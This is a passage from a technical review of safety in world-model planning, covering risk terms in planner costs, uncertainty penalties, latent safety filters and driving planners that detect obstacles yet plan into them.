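C(τ) = d(τ₁₀) + λ × R(τ)

where d(τ₁₀) is the predicted distance to the goal at step 10, R is a risk term and λ is its weight.

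Suppose that a straight path goes through an obstacle and ends 1 m from the goal, while a detour ends 2.5 m from the goal and never comes closer than 0.8 m to anything. Let R be minus the smallest distance to an obstacle along the path:

| Path | Distance to goal at step 10 | Smallest distance to an obstacle | Cost, λ = 0 | Cost, λ = 1 | Cost, λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 1.0 m | 0 m | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
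| Detour | 2.5 m | 0.8 m | 2.5 | 1.7 | −1.5 |

With λ = 0, the collision has no penalty, so the planner takes the straight path. It switches to the detour only if 0.8λ exceeds 1.5, which means λ must be greater than 1.875.

An obstacle could still affect the plan at λ = 0 if the model predicted that the robot would stop on impact, because the final position would then be further from the goal. But episodes end on collision, so the training data contain no examples of a robot stopped by an obstacle.

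### Prediction error and planning quality

Wang first compared the four models without a risk term, over 200 episodes each:

| Model | Prediction error at 10 steps | Average reward | Collisions | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSSM | 0.720 | −1.97 | 12% | 78% |
| Ensemble | 0.898 | −4.49 | 38% | 52% |
| Residual | 1.176 | −2.54 | 18% | 72% |
| Pure Learned | 1.470 | −2.15 | 14% | 76% |

Pure Learned had twice the RSSM's prediction error but earned almost the same reward. Increasing the training data from 25 to 400 episodes cut Pure Learned's error from 3.42 to 1.01, but the collision rate fell only from 16 to 14 per cent.

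Statistical tests indicated that the average rewards of RSSM, Residual and Pure Learned are within 1 point of each other. The evidence is slightly weaker than Wang suggests. Wang writes in the appendix that all three p-values are below a stricter threshold of 0.017, but two of them, 0.018 and 0.042, are above it. The Ensemble is harder to explain, since it predicts better than the Residual model but collides about twice as often.

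Wang argues that many prediction errors are shared by all the candidate sequences, so they don't change the ranking. Another possible reason is that at λ = 0 the cost function uses only the robot's final position, so errors in anything else don't affect the ranking.

Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, tested this second effect in a grid world where an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They added noise to a perfect model, either in variables the planner uses, such as the key's position, or mostly in ones it ignores, such as a colour. Two of the noisy models had almost the same total error, 0.151 and 0.152. The agent succeeded 97 per cent of the time with the model whose noise was confined to ignored variables, and 37 per cent with the model that had much of its noise in variables the planner uses.

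Wang, Fan and Huang then changed the task so that the colour determined which of two goals was correct and which was a hazard that ended the episode. This reversed the ranking of models with equal total error. A model that is good enough for one cost function can therefore be dangerous under another.

### Collision rates under four risk terms

Wang then kept the model and planner fixed and tried four risk terms. Every combination faced the same 200 starting positions, goals and obstacle layouts. The percentages are episodes that ended in a collision:

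| Risk term | What raises the cost | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model uncertainty | more variation among the model's predictions | 26% | 30% | 34% |
| Learned collision predictor | a higher estimated chance of collision | 26% | 16% | 14% |
| Time to collision | fewer steps until an obstacle is within 0.4 m | 26% | 12% | 11% |
| Minimum lidar distance | a shorter distance to the nearest obstacle | 26% | 4% | 1% |

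Adding the lidar distance to the cost almost eliminated collisions, although the world model and the search stayed the same. The robot's sensor readings already contained the information about obstacles, but the cost function did not use it without a risk term.

These results cannot be combined with those in the previous table. The rate of 26 per cent at λ = 0 matches none of the four models' collision rates, and Wang does not say which model produced it.

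The learned predictor cut collisions from 26 to 14 per cent, a reduction of a little under half, though Wang also describes it as an order of magnitude. Only the lidar term reduced collisions more than tenfold.

The comparison doesn't report how often the robot reached its goal under each risk term, and a robot could avoid collisions just by staying in an open corner. With the lidar term at λ = 5, one extra metre of clearance makes up for five metres of distance to the goal. Wang warns that too large a weight can keep a robot from reaching its goal, so the robot may have completed fewer journeys in the runs that produced the 1 per cent figure.

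### Where the obstacle information came from

Wang says that the lidar term uses "predicted" lidar distances but does not require the model to predict where the robot will be, which is hard to reconcile. According to the appendix, the world model predicts the robot's position at each step, and the program measures the distance from that position to the obstacles as the robot currently observes them. The calculation assumes that the obstacles stay still for all 10 steps.

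The lidar term therefore depends on the robot's predicted movement but not on any prediction about the obstacles. Frequent replanning probably limits the harm from treating moving obstacles as fixed, since the robot updates their positions at every step.

This is strong evidence of action-side sufficiency, because the planner finds safe actions once it receives the obstacles' positions and a risk term that penalizes collisions. It doesn't show that the planner can use obstacles represented in a world model's latent state. To test that, an experimenter could calculate the risk term from lidar readings predicted by an RSSM, and then edit an obstacle in the RSSM's latent state.

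A risk term changes how the planner ranks its options, whereas a safety filter is a separate module that blocks an unsafe action after the planner has chosen it. Some driving planners are similarly guided towards plans that avoid an obstacle.

According to the appendix, the learned collision predictor's only inputs are the robot's position, heading, velocities and action. The obstacles move to new places in every episode, so these inputs don't show where they are. Yet the predictor separated collisions from other steps with an AUROC of 0.97. Speed might help a little, because a fast robot is more likely to hit something, but it is unlikely to explain such a high score. Unless the appendix leaves out an input, it is unclear what the predictor learned.

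### Why penalising uncertainty can cause collisions

A search can choose unfamiliar plans that look better than they are, as happened when Chang and colleagues added search to MR.Q. Penalties on model uncertainty are meant to prevent this. *Nothing to Disagree About* (Khan and Šiljak, 2026) explains that the algorithm MOPO subtracts an uncertainty estimate from the reward, while another algorithm, MOReL, ends a rollout with a penalty once it reaches unfamiliar states.

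But a predictable future can still be a dangerous one, as with the added rollouts that steered DreamerV3 towards confident predictions.

Suppose a safe path ends 1 m from the goal with an uncertainty of 0.4, while a path through an obstacle ends 1.5 m from the goal with an uncertainty of 0.1. With no penalty on uncertainty, the planner takes the safe path. With λ = 5, the safe path scores 1 + 5 × 0.4 = 3 and the other scores 1.5 + 5 × 0.1 = 2, so the penalty makes the planner choose the path through the obstacle, which has the lower score.

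In Wang's arena, the correlation between uncertainty and closeness to an obstacle was only 0.11. It was 0.04 in open space, 0.21 near fixed obstacles and −0.06 near moving ones. Wang suggests that moving obstacles are predictable once the robot has seen them, so the penalty steers the robot away from uncertain open space and towards narrow gaps. The Ensemble's correlation should also be weak, for the simpler reason that its uncertainty concerns only the robot's own motion.

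These numbers don't support Wang's claim that uncertainty is "anti-correlated with safety" in any strong sense. The overall correlation with danger is weak but positive, and uncertainty identified collisions slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.60). The only negative figure, −0.06 near moving obstacles, is very small.

The increase in collisions is also less certain than the decrease under the other terms. Wang tested the difference between the uncertainty term and the learned predictor at λ = 5, but not the rise from 26 to 34 per cent. If the two sets of 200 episodes were independent, a difference that large would occur by chance about 8 per cent of the time. Because the episodes had the same layouts, a paired test could be more sensitive. The result gives no sign that the penalty made the robot safer, but it is moderate evidence that the penalty did harm.

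Other experiments also found that uncertainty estimates can fail to reveal danger. Khan and Šiljak trained several copies of a camera-based world model for a robot that pushes a block. When they made the floor slippery, the error in the block's predicted position rose to 2.79 times its usual level, but disagreement among the copies fell to 0.77 times its usual level. A change in lighting, which had no effect on the physics, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did. The copies' predictions largely didn't take into account how the block had responded to earlier pushes, so they were all wrong in the same way.

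*The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap* (Kwon, Delavari and colleagues, 2026) tests whether uncertainty in a camera-based driving model can be used to detect obstacles. Disagreement among the model's five prediction networks detected them no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.52. A probe of the latent state scored 0.85 on states computed from real images and 0.71 after 15 imagined steps. The planner avoided no obstacles on its own, but avoided all 28 when it was given their coordinates along with penalties and steering rules. The study used a single trained model. Its cost function rewarded uncertainty to encourage exploration, so the study doesn't test an uncertainty penalty.

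In their survey of safe world models, Wang and colleagues recommend checking uncertainty estimates in the rare conditions where planning will depend on them. They also warn that a large penalty isn't always safer, because an overcautious agent may never collect the data that would reduce its uncertainty.

### Predicting a fall and charging for it

Wang's comparison of risk terms covers one simulated arena and no camera images. Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues studied a similar question with images in *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026). Their tasks include crossing thin ice or a cracked floor, where the agent may fall and never reach the goal. They used LeWorldModel, which predicts the latent state of future images, and kept it frozen while they changed the planner.

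Like MuZero's dynamics network, LeWorldModel predicts a single future, which training pushes towards the average of the possible outcomes. On thin ice, the average lies between crossing and falling, so the planner never evaluates a fall. The planner's usual cost is the squared distance between the predicted final latent state and the latent state of a goal image. An agent that has fallen through the ice near the goal can therefore have a low cost even though it is stuck.

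Chowdhury and colleagues changed these two things separately. They added a network that generates eight possible futures for each plan, and they replaced the latent distance with a learned estimate of the time needed to reach the goal. Suppose crossing the ice takes 10 steps but fails half the time, and a fall uses up the whole 50-step episode. The expected time is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30 steps, so a safe 20-step detour is better.

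The average success rates on four tasks were:

| Predicted futures | Scored by latent distance | Scored by time to goal |
|---|---|---|
| One | 55.4% | 67.9% |
| Eight | 61.9% | 88.9% |

Giving the planner predictions of possible falls raised success by 6.5 points under the old cost function, latent distance, and by 21 points under the new one. In one task, where a robot arm could break, adding predictions of possible breakage lowered success from 56.0 to 44.5 per cent under the old cost function. Predicting a hazard helped little, and sometimes reduced success, unless the cost function also penalised it.

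The time estimate learned to penalise falls without labels. No recorded episode showed an agent climbing out of the ice, so training could make the estimated time from a fallen state very long. This works only if the estimate can differ by direction, since falling in takes one step. When Chowdhury and colleagues forced the estimate to be the same in both directions, success dropped from 88.9 to 61.1 per cent.

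The full method, which can also change its plan after new observations, still succeeded only 13.5 per cent of the time on a task where the agent had to push a block around a pit. The safe route was usually too long for its planning horizon. LeWorldModel's usual planner, which pushed the block straight across, succeeded 37.5 per cent of the time.

A collision cost also has to cover hazards outside the current image. *MonoMPC*, a navigation planner, estimates collision risk from the latest image alone and can rate a path as safe when an obstacle is just out of view. *Model-Based Imitation Learning For Monocular Vision-Based Navigation* (2026) reports that MonoMPC collided in 37, 23 and 70 per cent of runs in three sets of tests, while a new planner that also uses earlier images collided in 7, 3 and 0 per cent. The new planner differs in other ways, so the earlier images may not account for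 the whole improvement.

### When the cost function drowns out a variable

A cost function can include a variable but give it almost no weight. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Models*, found this in TwoRoom, a simulated environment where the agent must go through a doorway to reach a goal in the next room. A linear probe read the agent's position from LeWorldModel's latent state almost perfectly (R² = 0.998), but the planner reached the goal only 1.7 per cent of the time.

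The planner's cost was the squared distance in all directions of the latent space. The directions that encode position made up only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent of that cost. Success rose to 90.8 per cent when Li and colleagues calculated the cost from those directions alone, but stayed at 1.7 per cent when they used only the remaining directions. The original planner resembles the agent in the lava example that detects the hazard but penalises it too little.

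In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, Singh (2026) replaced the cost in another LeWorldModel planner with an estimate of how many steps separate two images. For goals 100 steps away, the success rate rose from 26 to 98 per cent. The new cost was 24 per cent higher for two points on opposite sides of the wall than for two equally distant points in the same room. The old cost was 4 per cent lower, so it slightly favoured plans that ignored the wall.

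The learned cost worked less well with the weights released by LeWorldModel's developers. The planner reached 34 per cent of goals with it, compared with 70 per cent with a simpler cost based on decoded position. Singh attributes this to less accurate rollouts, in which the learned cost had to score states unlike those of real images.

### Scoring a step the robot never reaches

A planner's cost also depends on which step of the rollout it uses. Wang's robot measures its distance to the goal at step 10 of the rollout but replans after each action, so it may never reach the position for which it chose that action.

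A cost based only on the final step can cause an agent to put off moving indefinitely. Suppose the goal is four steps away and the planner looks five steps ahead. One plan goes straight to the goal and waits there for a step. Another waits for a step first and then goes. Both end at the goal, so they have the same cost. If the agent waits first, it faces the same choice after replanning and may wait again.

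Vesessook and Yang studied this mismatch in LeWorldModel-style planners (*Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML). They fixed planning in TwoRoom and in PushT, a block-pushing task, by scoring the last step that the agent would actually carry out. A running cost, which adds up the cost over the steps of the rollout, substantially improved results across a broader set of standard tasks. Poor results with the original scoring could have made a usable world model look faulty.

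These two repairs affect safety differently. A planner that scores only the last step it will carry out can miss a hazard on the way there or just beyond. A running cost can include every predicted position, as the minimum lidar distance does.

Neither repair was enough in a version of TwoRoom where the agent has to use a distant door. The best planner with a single latent cost succeeded 26.5 per cent of the time. Vesessook and Yang reached 78.8 to 92.7 per cent by giving the agent intermediate waypoints and a local controller to move between them. Retrieving the nearest recorded example also worked well, so the waypoints may not have depended much on the world model.

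### Failures that a new cost function cannot fix

A planner can fail because its search misses a good plan or because its cost function scores that plan poorly. In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated these causes by giving failed planners a solution known to work. If the planner's own cost function rated that solution above every plan the planner had considered, the search was at fault. Otherwise, the scoring was at fault.

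In PushT, the search missed the solution in 29 of 34 failures with one world model and 23 of 28 with another. In Metaworld, a set of tasks for a robot arm, all 152 failures came from scoring. But the cost function separated Metaworld successes from failures well when Jia and colleagues applied it to what really happened, with an AUROC of 0.94. Its AUROC was 0.54 when applied to the model's predictions, so most of the problem came from the predictions.

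A collision cost can help Wang's robot only if at least one of the 50 sampled sequences avoids the obstacle and the model predicts that sequence's path accurately enough for the planner to rank it first.

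## Safety filters that read a world model's latent state

A latent safety filter checks each action the planner proposes and substitutes a safer one if the world model predicts that the action would make a failure unavoidable. Unlike a risk term in the planner's cost, the filter leaves the planner unchanged. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) introduced the method for failures that are easy to see but hard to define with a formula, such as spilling sweets from an open bag.

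### How the filter decides

The filter starts with a failure classifier ℓ, a small network that reads the latent state z and outputs a positive number for a safe situation and a negative one for a failure. It learns from recorded images that people labelled safe or failed.

The classifier recognises a spill only once it has happened. To step in earlier, the filter needs a safety value V, defined by the safety Bellman equation:

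V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), maxₐ E[V(z′)] }

z′ is the next latent state that the world model predicts after action a. If the model's predictions are random, E averages over the possible next states. The maximum picks the action with the best expected outcome. The minimum keeps the worst moment of the imagined future, so a later success can't make up for a failure the way it could in a sum of rewards. If V is negative, the model predicts a failure whatever the robot does.

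Suppose the bag is upright and ℓ is 2. Lifting it slowly leads to a state with a V of 0.5, and jerking it up leads to one with a V of −1. Lifting slowly is the better action, so the current V is min(2, 0.5) = 0.5. If the bag is swinging so hard that every action leads to a V of −1, the current V is −1, even though nothing has spilled and ℓ is still positive. In a simulated task where a robot knocked over two blocks, V turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip. The classifier's output turned negative only at step 28, when they had fallen.

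Nakamura and colleagues compute V by reinforcement learning inside the world model's rollouts, using a slightly different equation:

V(z) = (1 − γ) ℓ(z) + γ min{ ℓ(z), maxₐ E[V(z′)] }

The discount γ, a number below 1, makes repeated updates converge to a single solution. The same training produces a safety policy, which chooses the action with the highest value. While the robot is working, the world model predicts only one step ahead. If the predicted state's V is above a threshold ε, the robot carries out the proposed action. Otherwise, it carries out the safety policy's action.

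### The Skittles experiment

Nakamura and colleagues tested the filter on a robot arm that had to pick up an open bag of Skittles. They trained the world model on 1,300 recordings, of which 1,000 showed random movements, 150 lifts without a spill and 150 lifts with one. They also trained a task policy to make a dangerous mistake, using 100 demonstrations in which the arm lifted the bag by its closed end while the opening was sealed so that nothing fell out.

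With the bag open, this policy spilled Skittles in 73.4 per cent of 15 runs (11 runs) without the filter and 26.4 per cent (4 runs) with it. In three of those four runs, it spilled only one Skittle. The filter did not hinder a competent policy, which dropped one Skittle in 15 runs both with and without it.

The same filter failed to prevent spills from bags of Classic and Peanut M&M's, which are stiffer. With the Classic bag, the filter began to override the movement before the spill but could not prevent it. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the image encoder recognised the new bags as similar, but that the model's predictions of how a bag moves did not carry over to them.

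An override rule makes the action depend on V by design. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) showed this by letting a user specify the hazard with a picture of the outcome to avoid. The filter measures how similar the current latent state is to the picture's latent state. When a person steered a robot arm to sweep chocolates across a table, the filter stepped in near whichever region the picture showed.

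The filter needed an extra network to make similarity in the latent space match similarity in position. In a simulated driving task, the filter rated 48 per cent of unsafe states as safe without that network, compared with 8 per cent with it.

### Hazards missing from the latent state

A filter can't respond to a hazard that the latent state lacks. A value-equivalent model may omit a hazard that doesn't affect the reward, or the robot's sensors may never have detected it. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) studies the second case. A robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72 °C. One filter used a world model trained on colour images, and another used a model that also received infrared images. In 20 trials each, the colour-only filter failed to lift the pan 85 per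 cent of the time, and the other filter never failed.

A probe's accuracy overstated how informative the colour images were. It correctly classified 87 per cent of them as safe or overheated, but its accuracy was only 63 per cent with the two classes weighted equally. The colour images removed about 22 per cent of the uncertainty about the label, compared with about 80 per cent for the infrared images.

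Kim and colleagues then trained a third world model to reconstruct infrared images from colour input. Its encoder was no more informative about overheating, removing only 15 per cent of the uncertainty, but its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The model had apparently learned that lifting reduces the risk, without being able to estimate the wax's temperature. As a result, it intervened earlier than the filter with infrared input, and at more variable temperatures. A filter can therefore act safely without a good estimate of the hazard if the same response is always safe.

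In Kim and colleagues' other task, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. A camera shows a spill once it happens but can't show beforehand whether the bottle is full. The camera-only model gave a spill probability below 0.2 to more than half of the movements that caused a spill. Kim and colleagues therefore lowered the probability at which the camera-only filter would step in, aiming to let through about 12 per cent of spills. With a full bottle, the robot spilled rice in 14 per cent of runs, both with this filter and with one that also used a touch sensor. With an empty bottle, the filter with the touch sensor allowed 60 per cent of the harmless pours, while the camera-only filter allowed 18 per cent.

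### A perfect model that misses the danger

Checking a world model's predictions doesn't always reveal that its latent state omits a hazard. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) proves that a latent model can be exact, and its safety signal can always read "safe", while the real system becomes more and more unsafe.

One of their examples is a pole balanced on a cart that must stay on a track. The encoder keeps only the pole's angle and how fast it is changing. Without friction, these two numbers and the motor command determine the pole's future exactly, so the model makes no errors even though it omits the cart's position. Two runs started with the same pole angle but different cart positions and speeds. Their latent states were identical throughout, yet one cart ran off the track after 1.8 seconds and the other ran off the opposite end after 9.0 seconds. No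 monitor that reads only the latent states and motor commands can distinguish these runs, however much history it keeps.

A missing variable does less damage if its effect on safety is limited. Let h be the true safety of a situation, and let φ(z) be a latent safety score that is no higher than h for one reference situation with latent state z. If D(z) is the most that true safety can fall between that reference and any other reachable situation with the same z, then

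h ≥ φ(z) − D(z)

If the score is 0.5 and D is 0.4, true safety is at least 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. In the cart example, D is unbounded because the cart can roll any distance away without changing the latent state.

Mootz and colleagues also trained 60 small encoders for the cart and pole, half of them with an extra loss that rewarded encoding the cart's position. Controllers kept the cart on the track with 59 of the encoders. For the 29 successful encoders without the extra loss, the estimated margin was so large that no score would have been high enough to guarantee safety. For 29 of the 30 encoders with the extra loss, some scores would have been high enough. Prediction error did not identify the better encoders and was slightly higher for them on average. A controller can therefore behave safely even if its latent state doesn't contain enough information to confirm that it is safe.

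### Safe and unsafe transitions in one cell

If a safe and an unsafe situation share a latent state, the filter has to make the same decision about an action in both. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, November 2026) measures how many safe actions this forces a filter to refuse. Recorded latent states are almost never equal, so the paper groups similar latent states and actions into cells.

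Suppose one cell contains 90 safe transitions and 10 that end in a collision, and the other cells together contain 110 safe transitions and no collisions. If a filter makes one decision per cell, accepting this cell lets through all 10 collisions, and refusing it blocks 90 of the 200 safe transitions. Deciding at random reduces one error only by increasing the other. Refusing nine times out of ten would, on average, let through one collision and block 81 safe transitions.

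The overlap is the share of safe transitions that are in a cell with an unsafe one, here 45 per cent. Mootz and colleagues prove that a filter with one decision per cell must refuse at least this share of safe transitions to avoid accepting any of the recorded hazards. If the latent state also included the obstacle's position, the cell might split into one with 85 safe transitions and no collisions and another with 5 safe transitions and 10 collisions. The overlap would then be 5 out of 200 safe transitions, or 2.5 per cent.

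### Three places to add safety labels

Mootz and colleagues compared three designs in a simulated maze where a planner pushes a ball towards a goal. A randomly placed block is visible in the camera images but doesn't affect the readings of the ball's position and speed. When the filter refuses an action, the ball brakes.

Depending on the design, the safety labels train a classifier on top of an unchanged world model, the world model itself, or a separate encoder that only the filter uses. The researchers set each filter's threshold so that it would accept about 2 per cent of hazardous actions. They also made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was hazardous in one scene and safe in the other.

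| What the labels train | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Block hazards accepted | Scene pairs told apart | Reachable goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 0% | 39% |
| World model | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 10% | 32% |
| Separate encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 86% | 72% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72 per cent of the goals, but 37 per cent of all episodes ended with the ball hitting a wall and 11 per cent with it hitting the block. With the separate encoder, these figures fell to 6 and 1 per cent.

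The classifier-only filter accepted about 2 per cent of all hazards, as intended, but 15 per cent of those caused by the block. Its threshold limits the average acceptance rate over all hazards, so the filter can meet its target while missing many of the hazards that the latent state omits.

The planner used the same latent state as this classifier, and moving the block barely changed that state. The planner could therefore reach most of its goals with almost no information about the block.

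Adding the labels to the world model's training helped little, although Mootz and colleagues did only one training run, with one weight on the labels. The overlap also depends on the size of the cells. With twice as many cells for the latent states, it fell to about 85 per cent for the classifier-only design and 37 per cent for the separate encoder. A trained classifier can also distinguish transitions within a cell, which is why the filters refused fewer safe actions than one would expect from the overlap.

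A separate encoder can recover only information that the sensors provide. It could find the block because the camera showed it, but it could not have measured the wax's temperature from colour images that didn't reveal it.

### When the world model is outside its experience

The safety value also depends on the world model's predictions, which can be wrong in unfamiliar situations. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulation in which the training data never showed a car entering a certain danger zone. For actions that would take the car into the zone, the world model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place. A filter that relied on this prediction would let the car continue.

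Their filter, UNISafe, trains several networks to predict the next latent state and measures their disagreement, u. It sets a limit ε using recordings held back from training, so that familiar transitions rarely exceed it. The safety equation then uses a new failure score:

min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

where κ is a positive constant. The score is negative if the classifier detects a failure or if disagreement exceeds the limit. The filter therefore treats unfamiliar states as failures and learns to steer away before reaching them. In Wang's navigation experiment, by contrast, the uncertainty penalty was the only risk term, so a predictable collision had no extra cost.

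Seo and colleagues tested UNISafe on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. Across 1,000 starting positions, the task policy failed 41 per cent of the time without a filter, 30 per cent with the original latent filter and 20 per cent with UNISafe. The share of unfinished attempts rose from 1 to 8 per cent.

The networks can also make similar but wrong predictions. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) added a slippery area where a simulated car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks' disagreement stayed below UNISafe's limit until the car crashed. Cao and Bansal's own filter compares each predicted latent state with the one computed from the next observation. When recent errors are larger, the filter checks a wider range of latent states around the next prediction. It acts on the lowest safety value in that range.

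Cao and Bansal compared four filters in 480 runs with a robot that had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the world model received delayed images, their filter prevented twice as many failures as the best of the others. But it can respond only to errors that appear in the latent state. In Mootz and colleagues' cart-and-pole example, the prediction error is zero until the cart leaves the track.

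### Good planning with poor danger scores

In a November preprint, *The Sense Paradigm for World Models*, Hu (2026) tested planners in four small simulated environments where some steps can't be undone. A hard push can tip over a cup, an agent can walk off a cliff, a Sokoban box can get stuck against a wall, and a balanced pole can fall. The planner is given an observation of the goal, compares all 125 sequences of three actions, and chooses the one whose predicted latent state is closest to the goal's. The goal is three steps away, and an attempt succeeds only if the agent reaches it without an irreversible step.

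Hu compared LeWorldModel with two other established ways of training the encoder, VICReg and a target network. All three must stop the encoder from giving every image the same latent state. VICReg penalises states that vary too little, and a target network is a slowly changing copy of the encoder.

Hu's own method, Sense, trains the encoder to make distances short from each state to states that come later in the same recording. Its distance depends on direction:

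d(x → y) = Σ max(0, yᵢ − xᵢ)

If x is (0, 3) and y is (1, 0), the distance from x to y is 1, but the distance back is 3. As with Chowdhury and colleagues' estimate of the time to the goal, training makes the distance back from a tipped cup large because no recording shows a tipped cup standing up again. Sense uses this return distance as its danger score. For the other methods, Hu used the length of the step in latent space as the score.

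For each method, the table shows how well its danger score separates irreversible steps from ordinary ones (AUROC, where 0.5 is chance), followed by its planning success.

| Environment | LeWorldModel | VICReg | Target network | Sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0.58, 96% | 0.72, 98% | 0.92, 98% | 1.00, 99% |
| Cliff | 0.45, 100% | 0.63, 100% | 0.92, 11% | 1.00, 100% |
| Sokoban | 0.59, 100% | 0.92, 100% | 0.97, 38% | 1.00, 100% |
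| Pendulum | 0.39, 100% | 0.42, 100% | 0.05, 82% | 0.95, 100% |

LeWorldModel's planner succeeded almost every time, although its distances barely separated irreversible steps from ordinary ones. In Cliff, the target network ranked dangerous steps well but rarely reached the goal.

Planning can succeed without a representation of danger because the goal is close. At least one of the 125 action sequences reaches the goal, and an accurate model predicts a matching final state for that sequence. A sequence that goes over the cliff ends somewhere else, so the planner rejects it for missing the goal. The planner would choose the same actions if falling were harmless but left the agent in the wrong place.

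The difference appears when the goal is too far away to reach in three steps. The planner then has to choose the sequence that seems to bring it closer, which may lead over the cliff. At the longest distances Hu tested, the three established methods failed in 38 to 52 per cent of trials in Cup and 41 to 76 per cent in Cliff, mostly through irreversible steps. Sense failed in 0 per cent of trials in Cup and 1 per cent in Cliff. Better predictions did not solve the problem, since LeWorldModel still failed in 54 per cent of trials in Cup and 42 per cent in Cliff when the true physics replaced the learned predictions.

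Hu also tested an agent that looked only one step ahead, on Cliff goals where the direct path crossed the edge. With LeWorldModel, it reached none of the goals and fell in 64 per cent of runs. With Sense, it reached 87 per cent of the goals and never fell.

LeWorldModel's latent state may still contain information about damage despite the low danger scores, which are based on step length rather than a trained probe. The damage is often obvious in the images, which show water on the table beside a tipped cup and a fallen agent in a different shade. A probe might detect both easily, but the planner would use that information only where it changed the distance to the goal.

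## Driving planners: detected obstacles and the plans that hit them

On the road, the safety-relevant variable is often a single object, such as a car stopped in the lane. Doubts about whether driving planners use such objects began with a test in which a planner did almost as well without its cameras.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, tested VAD, a planner that detects the surrounding traffic, predicts its movement and plans the car's own path for the next three seconds. They ran VAD on nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives, and compared its plans with the path that the human driver took. They then corrupted either the images or the car's record of its own speed:

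| Input | Average distance from the driver's path | Plans that collide | Object detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 45.5 |
| Images with snow, fog, glare or rain | 0.44–0.45 m | 0.26–0.32% | 29.1–41.7 |
| Blank images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 0 |
| Speed halved | 3.19 m | 1.71% | 45.5 |
| Speed raised by half | 3.20 m | 3.08% | 45.5 |

With blank images, VAD detected nothing, but its plans were only 9 cm worse on average. Changing the speed by half made them nearly 3 m worse, even though VAD still detected objects as well as before. A small network given only the car's motion and a navigation command came within 0.35 m of the driver's path.

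Some dependence on speed is reasonable, because a car's position in three seconds depends mostly on how fast it is going. The recordings also make obstacles look unimportant, because the car drives straight ahead in 73.9 per cent of nuScenes and keeping the same speed is usually correct. The collision rate rises from 0.33 to 0.54 per cent when the images are blank, which suggests that the images do matter in a small number of scenes.

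These averages don't show what happens when an obstacle is in the way. VAD might fail to represent the obstacle, or represent it and plan as if it were not there.

### A driving model that is not a classical model-based agent

In October 2026, Cercola and colleagues studied this question using Alpamayo-1.5, a vision-language-action driving model from NVIDIA. The model takes images from four cameras and a record of the car's recent motion, writes a short passage of reasoning, and then generates a path for the next 6.4 seconds.

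Alpamayo-1.5 has an internal state that may represent a hazard and a separate trajectory generator that turns this state into a plan. The link between the two can fail in the same way as the link between a world model's latent state and its planner. This makes Alpamayo-1.5 relevant here, although it is not a model-based agent in the usual sense because it does not predict and compare the results of several candidate actions.

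The full formula for authority shows where an obstacle can enter:

Δ(e) = D( q(z(o₁, e)), q(z(o₀, e)) )

z(o, e) = F( v(o), e, trace(o) )

The symbols Δ, D, q, o₁ and o₀ mean the same as before, and e is now the car's recent motion. F combines e, the visual representation v and the trace (the model's written reasoning) into the state z that the trajectory generator receives. The obstacle can affect the plan through v or the trace, and Δ includes both effects.

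Cercola and colleagues measure how far ahead the plan goes and how often it enters the area of road that the obstacle occupies. They do not calculate D. They call authority insufficient if the obstacle changes the plan much less than some other input does and the plan still hits the obstacle.

### The same road with and without an obstacle

In the CARLA driving simulator, Cercola and colleagues placed a stationary object in the car's lane, 8 to 30 m ahead, and rendered matching scenes without it. They used 144 obstacle scenes and 24 empty ones from six sites, then 91 obstacle scenes and 12 empty ones from six new sites with a different layout and appearance.

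A linear probe of the visual representation separated obstacle scenes from empty ones with an AUROC of 0.998. In the same experiment, 58.1 per cent of the sampled plans at the first sites and 65.0 per cent at the new ones entered the obstacle's footprint. The planner produced such plans in every scene with an obstacle 8 to 12 m away.

The probe's score is less impressive than it looks, because the two scenes in each pair differ only in the obstacle and there were few empty scenes. A probe of the raw images might have scored nearly as well. But the test only had to show that information about the obstacle was available to the planner, which is all Cercola and colleagues claim.

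The intrusion rates include plans that responded to the obstacle. At a distance of 8 m, most plans braked almost to a stop, but too late to stay clear. Some of these collisions were also unavoidable. Even when the researchers supplied the obstacle's exact position, 14.5 per cent of plans at the first sites entered its footprint, all of them at 8 m, where a car or truck left no room to stop. The researchers do not report how many plans in the empty scenes crossed the same patch of road. That figure would show how much the obstacle changed the plans.

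### Planning again on the way to the obstacle

A single plan might matter little if the model corrected it a moment later. Cercola and colleagues tested this in AlpaSim, which reconstructs recorded drives and lets the model keep replanning as the car moves.

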